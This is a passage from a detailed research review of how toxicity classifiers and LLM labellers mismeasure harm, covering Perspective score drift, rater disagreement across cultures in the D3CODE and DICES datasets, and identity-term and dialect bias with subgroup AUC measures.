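Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models will continue them with something toxic. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues submitted the same texts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, although the two counts give 46%. Roughly 10,000 openings had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other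 way.

Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models and was only about six months old at the time. HELM scored each model's outputs when the model joined and kept the result. When they rescored the saved outputs, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Models in the middle of the ranking were so close together that small changes could move them many places. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

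Retraining can also make a new safety technique look better than it is. One method for making language models less toxic had a published toxicity figure of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published figure would have mistaken Jigsaw's update for progress. No fixed adjustment can correct for this, because the update changed the scores of different methods by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore old outputs before making comparisons. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest scoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model is added, and rescoring every earlier model if the control scores have changed.

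### Circular evaluation

Perspective's mistakes could also go unnoticed because some developers used it both to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to grade the finished models. Suppose Perspective gives high scores to harmless expressions that are common in one community. The filter removes much of that community's writing, so the model rarely learns to use those expressions. Perspective then gives the model a lower toxicity score because its output lacks them, which makes the filter's mistake look like an improvement in safety.

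Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for classifiers and for methods of steering what language models write, and then judged the results with Perspective or a benchmark it had labelled. A system would score better on such a test by copying Perspective's errors than by avoiding them.

Hartmann and colleagues base this account on published descriptions of how developers built and tested their systems. They did not measure how far the loop distorted any particular model, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The habit behind the loop is common. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically treat the output of an automated labeller or an LLM judge as the truth. Only 38% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

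### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective in research. The first five are technical and the rest concern governance.

| Requirement | What the tool's makers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version a citable number, and record the model, data and measure behind every result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
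| Contextuality | Let users supply the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from the systems it tests |
| Transparency | Open the model, the training data and the rating instructions to outside audit |
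| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Submit to continuous independent audits, and publish the findings and the repairs |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding, so that the tool survives the loss of any one funder |

The requirements most relevant to contested content are uncertainty and legitimacy. A tool that met the uncertainty requirement would in effect return a soft label, which would not show which group objected. Under the legitimacy requirement, developers would provide this information by documenting disagreement by the raters' identity and by the group that a text targets.

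Some of the requirements conflict with privacy. Publishing who the raters are and collecting a conversation's history require a tool's makers to hold more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they neither built a tool that meets their requirements nor estimated its cost. In their assessment, no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. They cite Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as a precedent for keeping a tool running.

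They also qualify their criticism of Perspective, noting that Jigsaw's openness made the tool's faults easier to find. Nobody has comparable evidence about closed competitors, so the long list of known faults does not show that Perspective was worse.

### A false trend from the word "you"

A stable and well-documented classifier can still mislead a researcher about how toxicity changes across a conversation. Yue's *"You" Is Not Toxic*, which is mainly about this problem, tests the common belief that replies become more toxic the deeper they sit in a thread, using 1.25 million news comments in about 271,000 threads. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the raters' gold labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Over five levels, the rise in Haiku's labels comes to 4.7 points, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments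 are toxic.

The rise occurs because Haiku tends to flag harmless comments that contain "you", and people address each other more as a thread goes on. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, "you" or a related word appears in 23% of those that open a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. When Yue compared only comments with the same number of such words, the false rise disappeared. Replacing "you" with "they" and similar words throughout a sample of about 61,000 comments removed two thirds of the rise.

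Yue tested whether Haiku was detecting subtle rudeness that the raters had missed, using comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or anything similar. Haiku still flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more such words. Another set of raters, who had seen the comment being answered, also found no rise with depth.

The false rise grew when Yue told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and it grew even more when Haiku reasoned before answering.

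### Splitting a measured trend into its parts

Yue's first proof shows exactly how a labeller's errors enter a trend. Call the trend in the human labels $L_{\text{human}}$ and the trend in the model's labels $L_{\text{model}}$. Let TPR be the model's recall, also called its true positive rate, and FPR its false positive rate. Then

$$L_{\text{model}} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,L_{\text{human}} + E_{\text{false}} + E_{\text{true}}.$$

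$E_{\text{false}}$ measures how much more common false positives become with depth, and $E_{\text{true}}$ measures the same for correct flags. If the model's error rates are the same at every depth, both terms are zero on average. The trend in the model's flags is then weaker than the human trend, but it has the same direction as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. Only errors that vary with depth can create or reverse a trend.

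Haiku's reported +0.93 points per level is the sum of about −0.06 from the scaled human trend, about +0.95 from the false positives and about +0.04 from the correct flags.

This also explains why a standard correction makes the estimate worse. Statisticians often divide a measured trend by TPR minus FPR to undo the weakening. For Haiku that difference is about 0.46, so dividing by it more than doubles the errors as well, and the "corrected" trend is +2.02.

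### Why high agreement does not settle it

Researchers who use a language model as a labeller usually check it against a few hundred human labels and report the agreement. Yue's second proof shows that this check provides little evidence about a trend, because Cohen's kappa reflects how many errors the labeller makes but not where they fall, and a trend depends on their placement.

If a labeller had a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, and flagged as many comments as the raters do, it would wrongly flag about 8,800 of the 1.25 million comments and miss about 8,800 toxic ones. If all the false flags fell on the deepest replies and all the misses on the opening comments, its labels would show a rise of 1.65 points per level. If the errors fell the other way round, they would show a fall of 1.30 points. Almost any trend in between is also possible.

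Those are worst cases, and real errors are rarely arranged that way. In Yue's tests, higher agreement usually went with smaller distortions, and no labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or made a flat one look significant. But on the news comments, the language models' kappas ranged from only 0.10 to 0.33, below the 0.43 of a single human rater. Agreement was also a bad way to choose among the models. When Yue made seven of them flag as many comments as the raters had, the two that agreed best with the raters, both of them versions of Claude, distorted the depth trend most.

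### Correcting a model with a designed sample

Yue's remedy, called Threadsafe, estimates the human trend directly and uses the model only to make this cheaper. The model and some simpler classifiers first score every comment. Human raters label a small pilot sample, from which a statistical model learns to predict the human label for all the other comments. The raters then label more comments in four waves. Threadsafe mostly picks comments that have a large influence on the trend and whose labels are hard to predict, but every comment has a known chance of selection. The estimate, leaving aside the pilot comments, is

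$$\hat{L} = \sum_i w_i p_i + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i (z_i - p_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the comment's weight in the trend, $p_i$ the predicted probability that raters would call it toxic, $z_i$ their actual label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), $\pi_i$ its chance of selection and *S* the sample that the raters labelled. The first sum is the trend computed from the predictions, and the second corrects it. If a comment had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, its prediction error counts 50 times, because it represents similar comments that the raters didn't label. On average the correction cancels the prediction errors, so even a very bad model makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

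About 1,000 gold labels, which gave a margin of error of 0.54 points per level, were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin was 0.16, too wide to distinguish the raters' slight downward trend from no trend. In simulated audits, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the human trend about 95% of the time. All the data was in English, and the only commercial models Yue tested were Claude models.

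Threadsafe corrects a model towards the gold labels, so any errors in those labels carry over to its estimates. Even the number of raters per comment can affect the result. Yue measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when it answers a toxic comment. The ratio was 2.39 when the gold labels used all of a comment's raters, but 1.63 when they used only one. Threadsafe would estimate either ratio accurately, but a researcher would still have to decide which one to treat as correct.

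### Errors that follow a community's way of speaking

Yue did not test dialects, but the equation for trends also applies to comparisons between communities. When Yue compared news sites, the human labels showed a clear difference in toxicity within 74 pairs of sites, and Haiku reversed the order in 16 of them. A classifier whose errors depend on a community's way of speaking will probably give that community a higher toxicity score even when it is not more toxic.

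Suppose 10% of comments are toxic in every community on a website. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments in every community. It wrongly flags 15% of the harmless comments in one community, whose ordinary expressions resemble insults, and 5% in the others. The measured toxicity rate will be 21.5% in that community and 12.5% in the others, although the true rates are equal.

If the community writes 2% of the comments, the classifier's kappa for the whole website is 0.67, compared with 0.68 if it had no bias. A validation sample of 1,000 random comments would include about 20 from the community, and the classifier would wrongly flag about three of them instead of the usual one, which nobody would notice. To find the problem, the developers would have to collect enough gold labels for that community's comments and calculate its false positive rate separately. They would still miss it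 if their raters misread the community's expressions in the same way as the classifier.

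## How much do people disagree, and does disagreement follow culture and values?

Raters can catch a classifier's mistakes about a community only if they understand that community, but most datasets include little information about who the raters were. D3CODE and DICES, two large datasets built by teams led by Google researchers, are exceptions that link each rating to details about the rater. Raters disagree a great deal in both datasets, but it is harder to tell how much of that disagreement follows culture and values and how much comes from individual temperament or error.

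### The same comments in 21 countries

For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues showed 4,554 English comments to 4,309 raters. They took the comments from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets and favoured difficult ones. Half were likely to be ambiguous, another 40% mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed various moral sentiments. People would probably agree more about typical comments on a news site.

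The researchers grouped the 21 countries into eight regions: the Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America, North America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere", which includes China. They recruited at least 450 people from each region and limited the share from any one gender or age group. Each rater judged 40 items, five of them attention checks, on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). At least three people in each region rated every comment.

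Half the raters saw a definition of extremely offensive language as profane, very impolite or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group. After rating the comments, everyone filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements measure how much a person values care (protecting others from harm), equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation).

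Davani, Díaz and colleagues found in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) that raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average offensiveness rating, 1.19, followed by those in Latin America with 1.13. Raters in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. The three exceptions were Western Europe with North America, sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian sphere, and the Sinosphere with Oceania. The differences remained after adjusting separately for age, gender and social status.

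These differences are still modest. The highest and lowest regions are 0.39 points apart, while ratings within a single region have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points.

The definition narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 18.95 among raters who saw no definition and 15.22 among those who saw one. This fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a short definition did little to increase agreement among raters. The D3CODE definition also described only the extreme end of the scale, so raters still had to decide what counted as slightly offensive.

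Countries within a region could differ a lot. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese average may partly reflect the raters' ages, since more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The differences between regions remained when Davani and colleagues left China out.

All the text was in English, and the raters had to read and write English well. In Brazil or Egypt, such people are unlikely to be typical of the country, and they may react differently to an insult in English than to one in Portuguese or Arabic. The study therefore shows how English-speaking people in 21 countries judge comments from mostly English-language websites. It did not test slurs that exist only in Arabic, which raters in Cairo and Chicago would judge differently because many in Chicago wouldn't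 know the words.

### What moral values explain

Davani and colleagues also split the variance in the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, by source. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest came from differences between comments and from variation not explained by the model. In rough terms, a typical country's average rating is a quarter of a point from the overall average, and a typical rater is more than 0.8 points from their own country's average.

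Some of that individual variation may reflect values, but the 39.5% measures only how severely a person rated comments overall. A person can rate severely because they are easily shocked or because they tend to use the top half of a scale.

Two of the six moral concerns, care and purity, helped explain the gaps between regions. Raters who scored higher on them tended to find comments more offensive, and average scores differed by region. Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect runs through another. The effect through care was statistically clear but small, at 0.034 points on average, and the effect through purity was only 0.007. In the Sinosphere, higher scores went with lower offensiveness ratings, a reversal the researchers trace to the Chinese data.

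Raters' values were more clearly linked to their ratings within countries than between them. A rater whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points higher, and the same difference in purity score went with ratings 0.05 points higher. Raters in countries with higher average care scores may also give higher ratings (the estimate was 0.27 points), but 21 countries are too few to be sure.

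One point is a large difference on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, but it goes with a difference in ratings of only about a sixth of the typical gap between a rater and their compatriots. Part of this small effect could come from a habit of choosing high numbers. Someone with that habit will agree strongly that compassion matters and will also rate comments as very offensive, whether or not the first judgement causes the second. The questionnaire results link moral values to disagreement, but they leave most of the disagreement between individuals unexplained.

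### What three raters per region can show

D3CODE is much better at comparing regions in general than at saying what a region thinks of one comment. If *n* randomly chosen people from a region rate a comment, and a share *p* of the region would call it offensive, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With three raters from an evenly divided region, the standard error of the estimated proportion is 0.29, so the 95% margin of error is more than 50 percentage points in each direction. Two evenly divided regions with three raters each would produce opposite majority verdicts half the time.

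A real split is also easy to miss with few raters. In the invented example, 20% of group A and 70% of group B call the satirical remark about a religious teaching toxic. With three raters from each group, there is about a 70% chance that most of A's raters say "not toxic" and most of B's say "toxic". In the other 30% of cases, the two majorities would agree or be reversed.

A region's average over all comments is much more precise because it includes ratings from more than 500 people. If those people are a fair sample, its standard error is roughly 0.04 points, which is small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regions.

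The same weakness affects Davani and colleagues' comparison with Perspective. They correlated Perspective's scores with each region's majority vote on each comment. The match was closest for Latin America and the Arab countries and weakest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. They suggest that Perspective resembles the stricter regions partly because it gives high scores, and partly because companies recruit many crowd workers in poorer countries. But most of the majority votes came from only a few raters each, so all these correlations are lower than they would be with more raters.

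### Provocative conversations with a chatbot

DICES has fewer texts and many more raters for each. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) sampled conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and split the sample into two sets.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, all in the United States | 173, in the United States and India |
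| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 after removals | About 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

The 104 remaining raters in DICES-350 (25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial) each judged every conversation. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. Of the verdicts, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

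The rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. With 16 questions per conversation, a rater who ticks "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions will call about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES will have arisen this way, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from error, poor task design and low-quality items.

Researchers compared how far DICES raters of each ethnicity agreed among themselves. Latine raters agreed most on a chance-corrected measure, but white raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the researchers measured the share who chose the most popular answer. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa also does, can make a group that calls nearly everything safe look divided, so which group agrees most in DICES depends on the measure.

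A larger gap separated the raters from Google's in-house safety experts, who write rating guidelines and had labelled all 350 conversations. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations; the expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse on 4%. The majority was more lenient even though a "yes" to any of 16 questions made a rater's verdict "unsafe". This gap need not reflect different values, because experts who write the rules may apply them more strictly than people seeing them for the first time.

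*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a later analysis of both sets, looked at combinations of rater traits. An intersectional effect exists when, for example, Black women's ratings differ from what one would predict by adding the average effects of being Black and being a woman. The analysis used a multilevel model to estimate the effects of traits while accounting for differences in how strict raters were and how bad conversations were. It found strong effects for combinations of ethnicity and gender, and for education among Indigenous raters. The effect of ethnicity also depended on how severe the content was.

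The 104 raters in DICES-350 span five ethnic groups and two genders, which leaves about ten people for each combination. They rated hundreds of conversations, so the data describes those ten people very well, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about everyone who shares their ethnicity and gender.

Group differences on individual conversations are also uncertain. When 22 Latine and 25 white raters judge the same conversation, the standard error of the difference between the two groups can reach 15 percentage points, in which case a gap would have to be close to 30 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

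### How much culture adds to age, gender and ethnicity

Raters in two countries may disagree because one group is older, as the Chinese raters in D3CODE were. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, of Columbia University and Google DeepMind, tried to separate such demographic effects from those of country in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (June 2026). They went through 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets, including D3CODE and DICES-990, that report both the raters' demographics and where they come from.

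The researchers grouped countries by culture using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. The map places each country on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Political scientists group the countries into cultural zones, which do not always follow geography. For example, the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

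They then fitted models of the form

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + D_i + C_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the rating that person *i* gives item *j*, $D_i$ is the combined effect of the person's age, gender and ethnicity, and $C_i$ is the effect of their cultural zone. The term $u_i$ captures how strict this person is for reasons the other terms miss, $v_j$ captures how bad the item is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If culture matters beyond demographics, adding $C_i$ should improve the fit and shrink the variance of $u_i$.

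It improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.64%. Half of that average comes from CulturalFrames, where people rated images for stereotypes and the variance fell by 18.5%. Raters from each culture saw a different set of images, however, so the drop may reflect differences between the images rather than between cultures. Without that dataset, the average reduction is about 2.7%.

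In D3CODE, cultural zone accounted for 4.8% of the variance between people. Differences between people make up somewhat over 40% of all the variance in that dataset, so cultural zone accounts for about 2% of the total. Demographics had effects of similar size across the eight datasets. A developer who knew a rater's age, gender, ethnicity and culture would still know little about how strict that person was.

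Saakyan and colleagues also asked how many items only one culture would object to. They divided the map into four quadrants, formed by its two axes, and called an item culturally sensitive if the majority of exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ raters from a quadrant call an item unsafe. If every true share was equally likely beforehand, the probability *H* that most people in the quadrant would call it unsafe is

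$$H = P(\theta > 0.5), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

The item's score for that quadrant is the quadrant's own *H* multiplied by $(1-H)$ for each of the other quadrants, and the item counts as sensitive if the score is above 0.5.

One example from D3CODE is a disgusted comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. *H* is 0.002 for the first group and 0.98 for the second. If only these two quadrants counted, the comment would score 0.98.

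This method classified 10.9% of the comments in D3CODE and 13.1% of the conversations in DICES-990 as culturally sensitive. In DICES-990, the two quadrants correspond to Indian and American raters. Most Indian raters but not most American raters objected to 107 conversations, while the reverse was true for 23.

Those rates depend heavily on the threshold. When Saakyan and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%. The lower threshold counts many items as culturally sensitive on little evidence. With three raters from each of four quadrants, two objections from one quadrant and none from the others are enough. Even if 30% of people in every quadrant objected to an item, chance alone would make about 5% of such items look culturally sensitive at 0.5, compared with about 0.4% at 0.7. Most quadrants in D3CODE had more than three raters per comment, so chance probably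 explains less of its 10.9% rate, but 3% is the safer figure.

Saakyan and colleagues call these items blind spots because a rater pool that lacked the objecting quadrant would label them safe. The term assumes that one group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe, which is a policy decision that the ratings can't settle. Saakyan and colleagues also warn that the quadrants are crude. Confucian and Orthodox European countries can fall in the same one, and a country's average position is a poor guide to its regions or citizens.

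### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Small effects of culture and demographics could mean that disagreement is mostly noise. Researchers have tested this by asking raters to explain their ratings, checking whether disagreement correlates with group membership, and predicting disagreement from the text.

When the raters for *ToxiREX* reviewed their disagreements, errors explained only some of them. Depending on the question, at least one rater had made an error on 2% to 21% of the comments, and at least one rater fundamentally rejected another's reading on up to 9%.

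This evidence is encouraging but narrow. It covers 47 of the 499 English comments, all labelled by the same three experts. The researchers also kept only comments that the raters already agreed were potentially toxic and carried a toxic implication. The disagreements were about details such as who the target was, so the exercise cannot show why people disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Crowd workers probably make more mistakes than experts.

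In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for polarisation, which they distinguish from mild disagreement. Ratings are polarised when they form separate peaks, for instance when many people choose 1 and many choose 5 but few choose 3. If men cluster at one peak and women at the other, gender explains the polarisation, because each group is fairly united. To test whether a trait explains polarisation, they compared the polarisation within a group that shares the trait with the polarisation within random groups of the same size. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and is close to 0 when the trait explains polarisation no better than chance.

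The DICES analysis covered only the questions about unfair bias. Ethnicity reached statistical significance in both DICES sets, while gender, age and education did so only in DICES-990. The effects were small, between 0.025 and 0.133 in size. In a dataset of social media comments that most often had five ratings each, the effect for transgender raters was 0.53, but it rests on 31 ratings. Only the sizes of these scores are safe to use, not their signs, because the formula makes a group's score positive when its members are unusually divided among themselves, whereas the paper's explanation treats a positive score as disagreement with everyone else.

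They also searched for comments whose polarisation no grouping of the raters could explain. They found many in the datasets with five or six ratings per comment and none in DICES. Much of this difference comes from the number of raters rather than the content. The search accepted any three raters as a group, and among a hundred people, three will nearly always agree. In the datasets with fewer ratings per comment, a comment may be unexplained only because the people who would have explained it were not in the pool.

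Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict from a comment's text alone how much its ratings would vary. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.29 to 0.31 for toxicity, 0.34 to 0.39 for offensive language and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech. These correlations would be near zero if disagreement were random error that affected all comments equally.

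The true relationship is probably stronger. Four or five ratings give a poor estimate of how much people in general disagree, and no model can predict the chance effects of who rated a comment. The hate speech dataset had about 11 ratings per text and gave the strongest correlations, as one would expect if small samples weakened the others. But predictable disagreement is not necessarily about values, since long or confusing comments will also predictably divide people.

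To single out comments with two opposed camps, Zhang and Çöltekin defined an opposition index:

$$\text{Index} = 2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the three quantities are the shares of raters at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. It is 0 if everybody is at one end and 1 if people split evenly between the extremes. One post in their data criticises men who use degrading words for their girlfriends, and quotes the words. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. Some people may have reacted to the quoted words and others to the point of the post. The models usually underestimated the index for comments like this one, so the most sharply contested content was also the hardest to identify in advance.

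None of these studies gives the percentage of disagreement that reflects real differences in judgement rather than error. Errors are common enough to matter, especially in DICES, where raters answered many questions. But disagreement depends on the text and, to some extent, on who is reading it, and random errors would not follow either.

### Weak averages and strong exceptions

The argument against paying much attention to groups is that they account for little of the variance in ratings. In D3CODE, country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance, and differences between individuals account for eleven times as much. A few of a particular Egyptian woman's earlier ratings would predict her judgement of a comment better than her nationality and gender would.

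However, these percentages make group differences look smaller than they are. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B rate the satirical remark, and 20% of A and 70% of B call it toxic. Someone guessing each rater's answer would be right at best 55% of the time without knowing the rater's group, and 75% of the time knowing it. Yet group membership explains only about a quarter of the variance in the answers. A gap of ten percentage points would explain about 1%. By the same arithmetic, 3.6% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 19 points between two equal groups answering a yes-or-no question. This conversion is rough because D3CODE has 21 countries and a five-point scale, but a 19-point gap would change the gold label on many closely divided comments.

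The more serious objection is that an average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose a second remark mocks something group A values, and 70% of A and 20% of B call it toxic. Across the two remarks, each group answers "toxic" 45% of the time. A model that estimates one average effect per group would find no difference, even though the groups are 50 points apart on each remark. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found the same problem in simulations and advise against pooling ratings across comments when looking for polarisation.

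*Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), an American study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, gives an early real example. It examined how raters' identities and beliefs affected their judgements of different kinds of text. As Maurer, Linde and Lapesa summarise it in *Who and What?* (2026), more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity ratings than other raters did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. Researchers who pooled the two kinds of text could have concluded that politics made little difference.

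The cultural group most tolerant of one comment can likewise be less tolerant than others of another. Saakyan and colleagues describe the comment about the Catholic Church, which offended only raters from a traditional quadrant, and one congratulating Uganda on its fight against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant considered the Uganda comment harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant.

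Maurer and colleagues tested how common such patterns are. They measured 327 linguistic features, such as the number of slurs or proper names in a text, and used a statistical model to look for features and rater traits that affected ratings, alone or in combination. Because they considered up to 5,264 possible effects, they used a method that pushes small and uncertain estimates towards zero, and counted only the effects that remained.

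In two of the four datasets, no single rater trait predicted the ratings by itself, but some combinations of factors did. Hateful words raised older raters' ratings more than younger raters'. Age also mattered more among people with strong political views. Older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger liberals.

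Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Moral concern for care was the only rater trait that had an effect by itself in both halves, which supports the original finding. Around 40% of the effects found in both halves involved combinations of rater traits and particular kinds of words. For instance, women seem to have given higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

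Only about half of the surviving effects in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the raters. Egyptian raters in one half reacted differently to abusive words, but those in the other half did not, although both halves judged the same comments. Another effect, in a hate speech dataset, arose by chance because Hindu raters happened to receive many of the posts with misspellings and non-Latin characters, and tended to rate them as not hateful. The general claim that reactions depend on both reader and text is therefore better supported than most claims about specific combinations of the two.

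In the fourth dataset, the traits that remained predictive in every analysis were whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought a website should remove it. These traits predict toxicity ratings well but explain little about them, because they measure nearly the same judgement.

The two positions are compatible. Group membership only weakly predicts an individual's ratings, but some content still divides groups sharply. Perhaps 3% to 10% of the items in these datasets would be acceptable to most cultural groups but not to one. The share is probably lower in everyday comments, since D3CODE's comments were selected to be difficult. A developer who compares only the groups' average ratings will miss these cases. Finding them requires comparing groups on individual comments or narrow topics, where most datasets have the fewest ratings.

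## Whose speech do single-score classifiers misjudge?

Early users of Perspective noticed that certain words inflated its toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own first tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because it named an identity. Dixon and colleagues explained why in 2018. People who write abuse often name the group they are abusing, so words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in toxic training examples, and the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

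Among the news comments that Borkan and colleagues analysed, 28% of those mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so such mentions do help predict toxicity. But 72% of the comments mentioning gay people were harmless, and a classifier that relies on such mentions will give many of them too high a score.

Dialect caused similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

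Sap and colleagues also told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading. The misread tweets were ambiguous to outsiders but not necessarily contested.

Newer systems have the same problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. These models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave higher scores to mainstream white English. The paper also cites Deas and colleagues, who found that toxicity filters had removed a disproportionate amount of the dialect from training text.

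Classifiers have also mistaken friendly insults for hostile ones. In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues scored tweets by prominent American drag queens with a widely used toxicity service, which rated a significant number of the queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults partly to practise coping with real ones, but a classifier that scores only the words cannot distinguish mock insults from real ones.

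HateCheck, a test set that Röttger and colleagues published in the same year, pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that use the same word, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Four classifiers, two of them commercial, correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. But they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

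### Measuring bias by subgroup

A false positive rate applies to one threshold, and websites choose different thresholds. Borkan and colleagues therefore built measures of bias from ROC AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one. They divide the test comments into a subgroup that mentions a particular identity and a "background" of all other comments. Each measure draws its toxic and non-toxic comments from a different combination of the two.

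| Measure | Non-toxic comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier cannot tell abuse from harmless talk when a comment mentions the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | Harmless comments about the group outscore abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives |
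| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | Abuse that mentions the group scores below harmless comments elsewhere, which leads to false negatives |

In symbols, if *s* is the score, the second measure for a group *g* is

$$\text{BPSN AUC}_g = P\big(s(x) < s(x')\big), \qquad x \in D_g^-,\; x' \in D^+,$$

where $D_g^-$ contains the non-toxic comments that mention the group and $D^+$ contains the toxic background comments.

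Borkan and colleagues tested the measures on 77,000 artificial sentences about 50 identities. For the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence about another identity 57% of the time. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when all of them contained the word, but it scored all of those sentences too high.

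By the sixth version, Jigsaw had added harmless text containing identity terms to the training data, and the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91. For "gay" it rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

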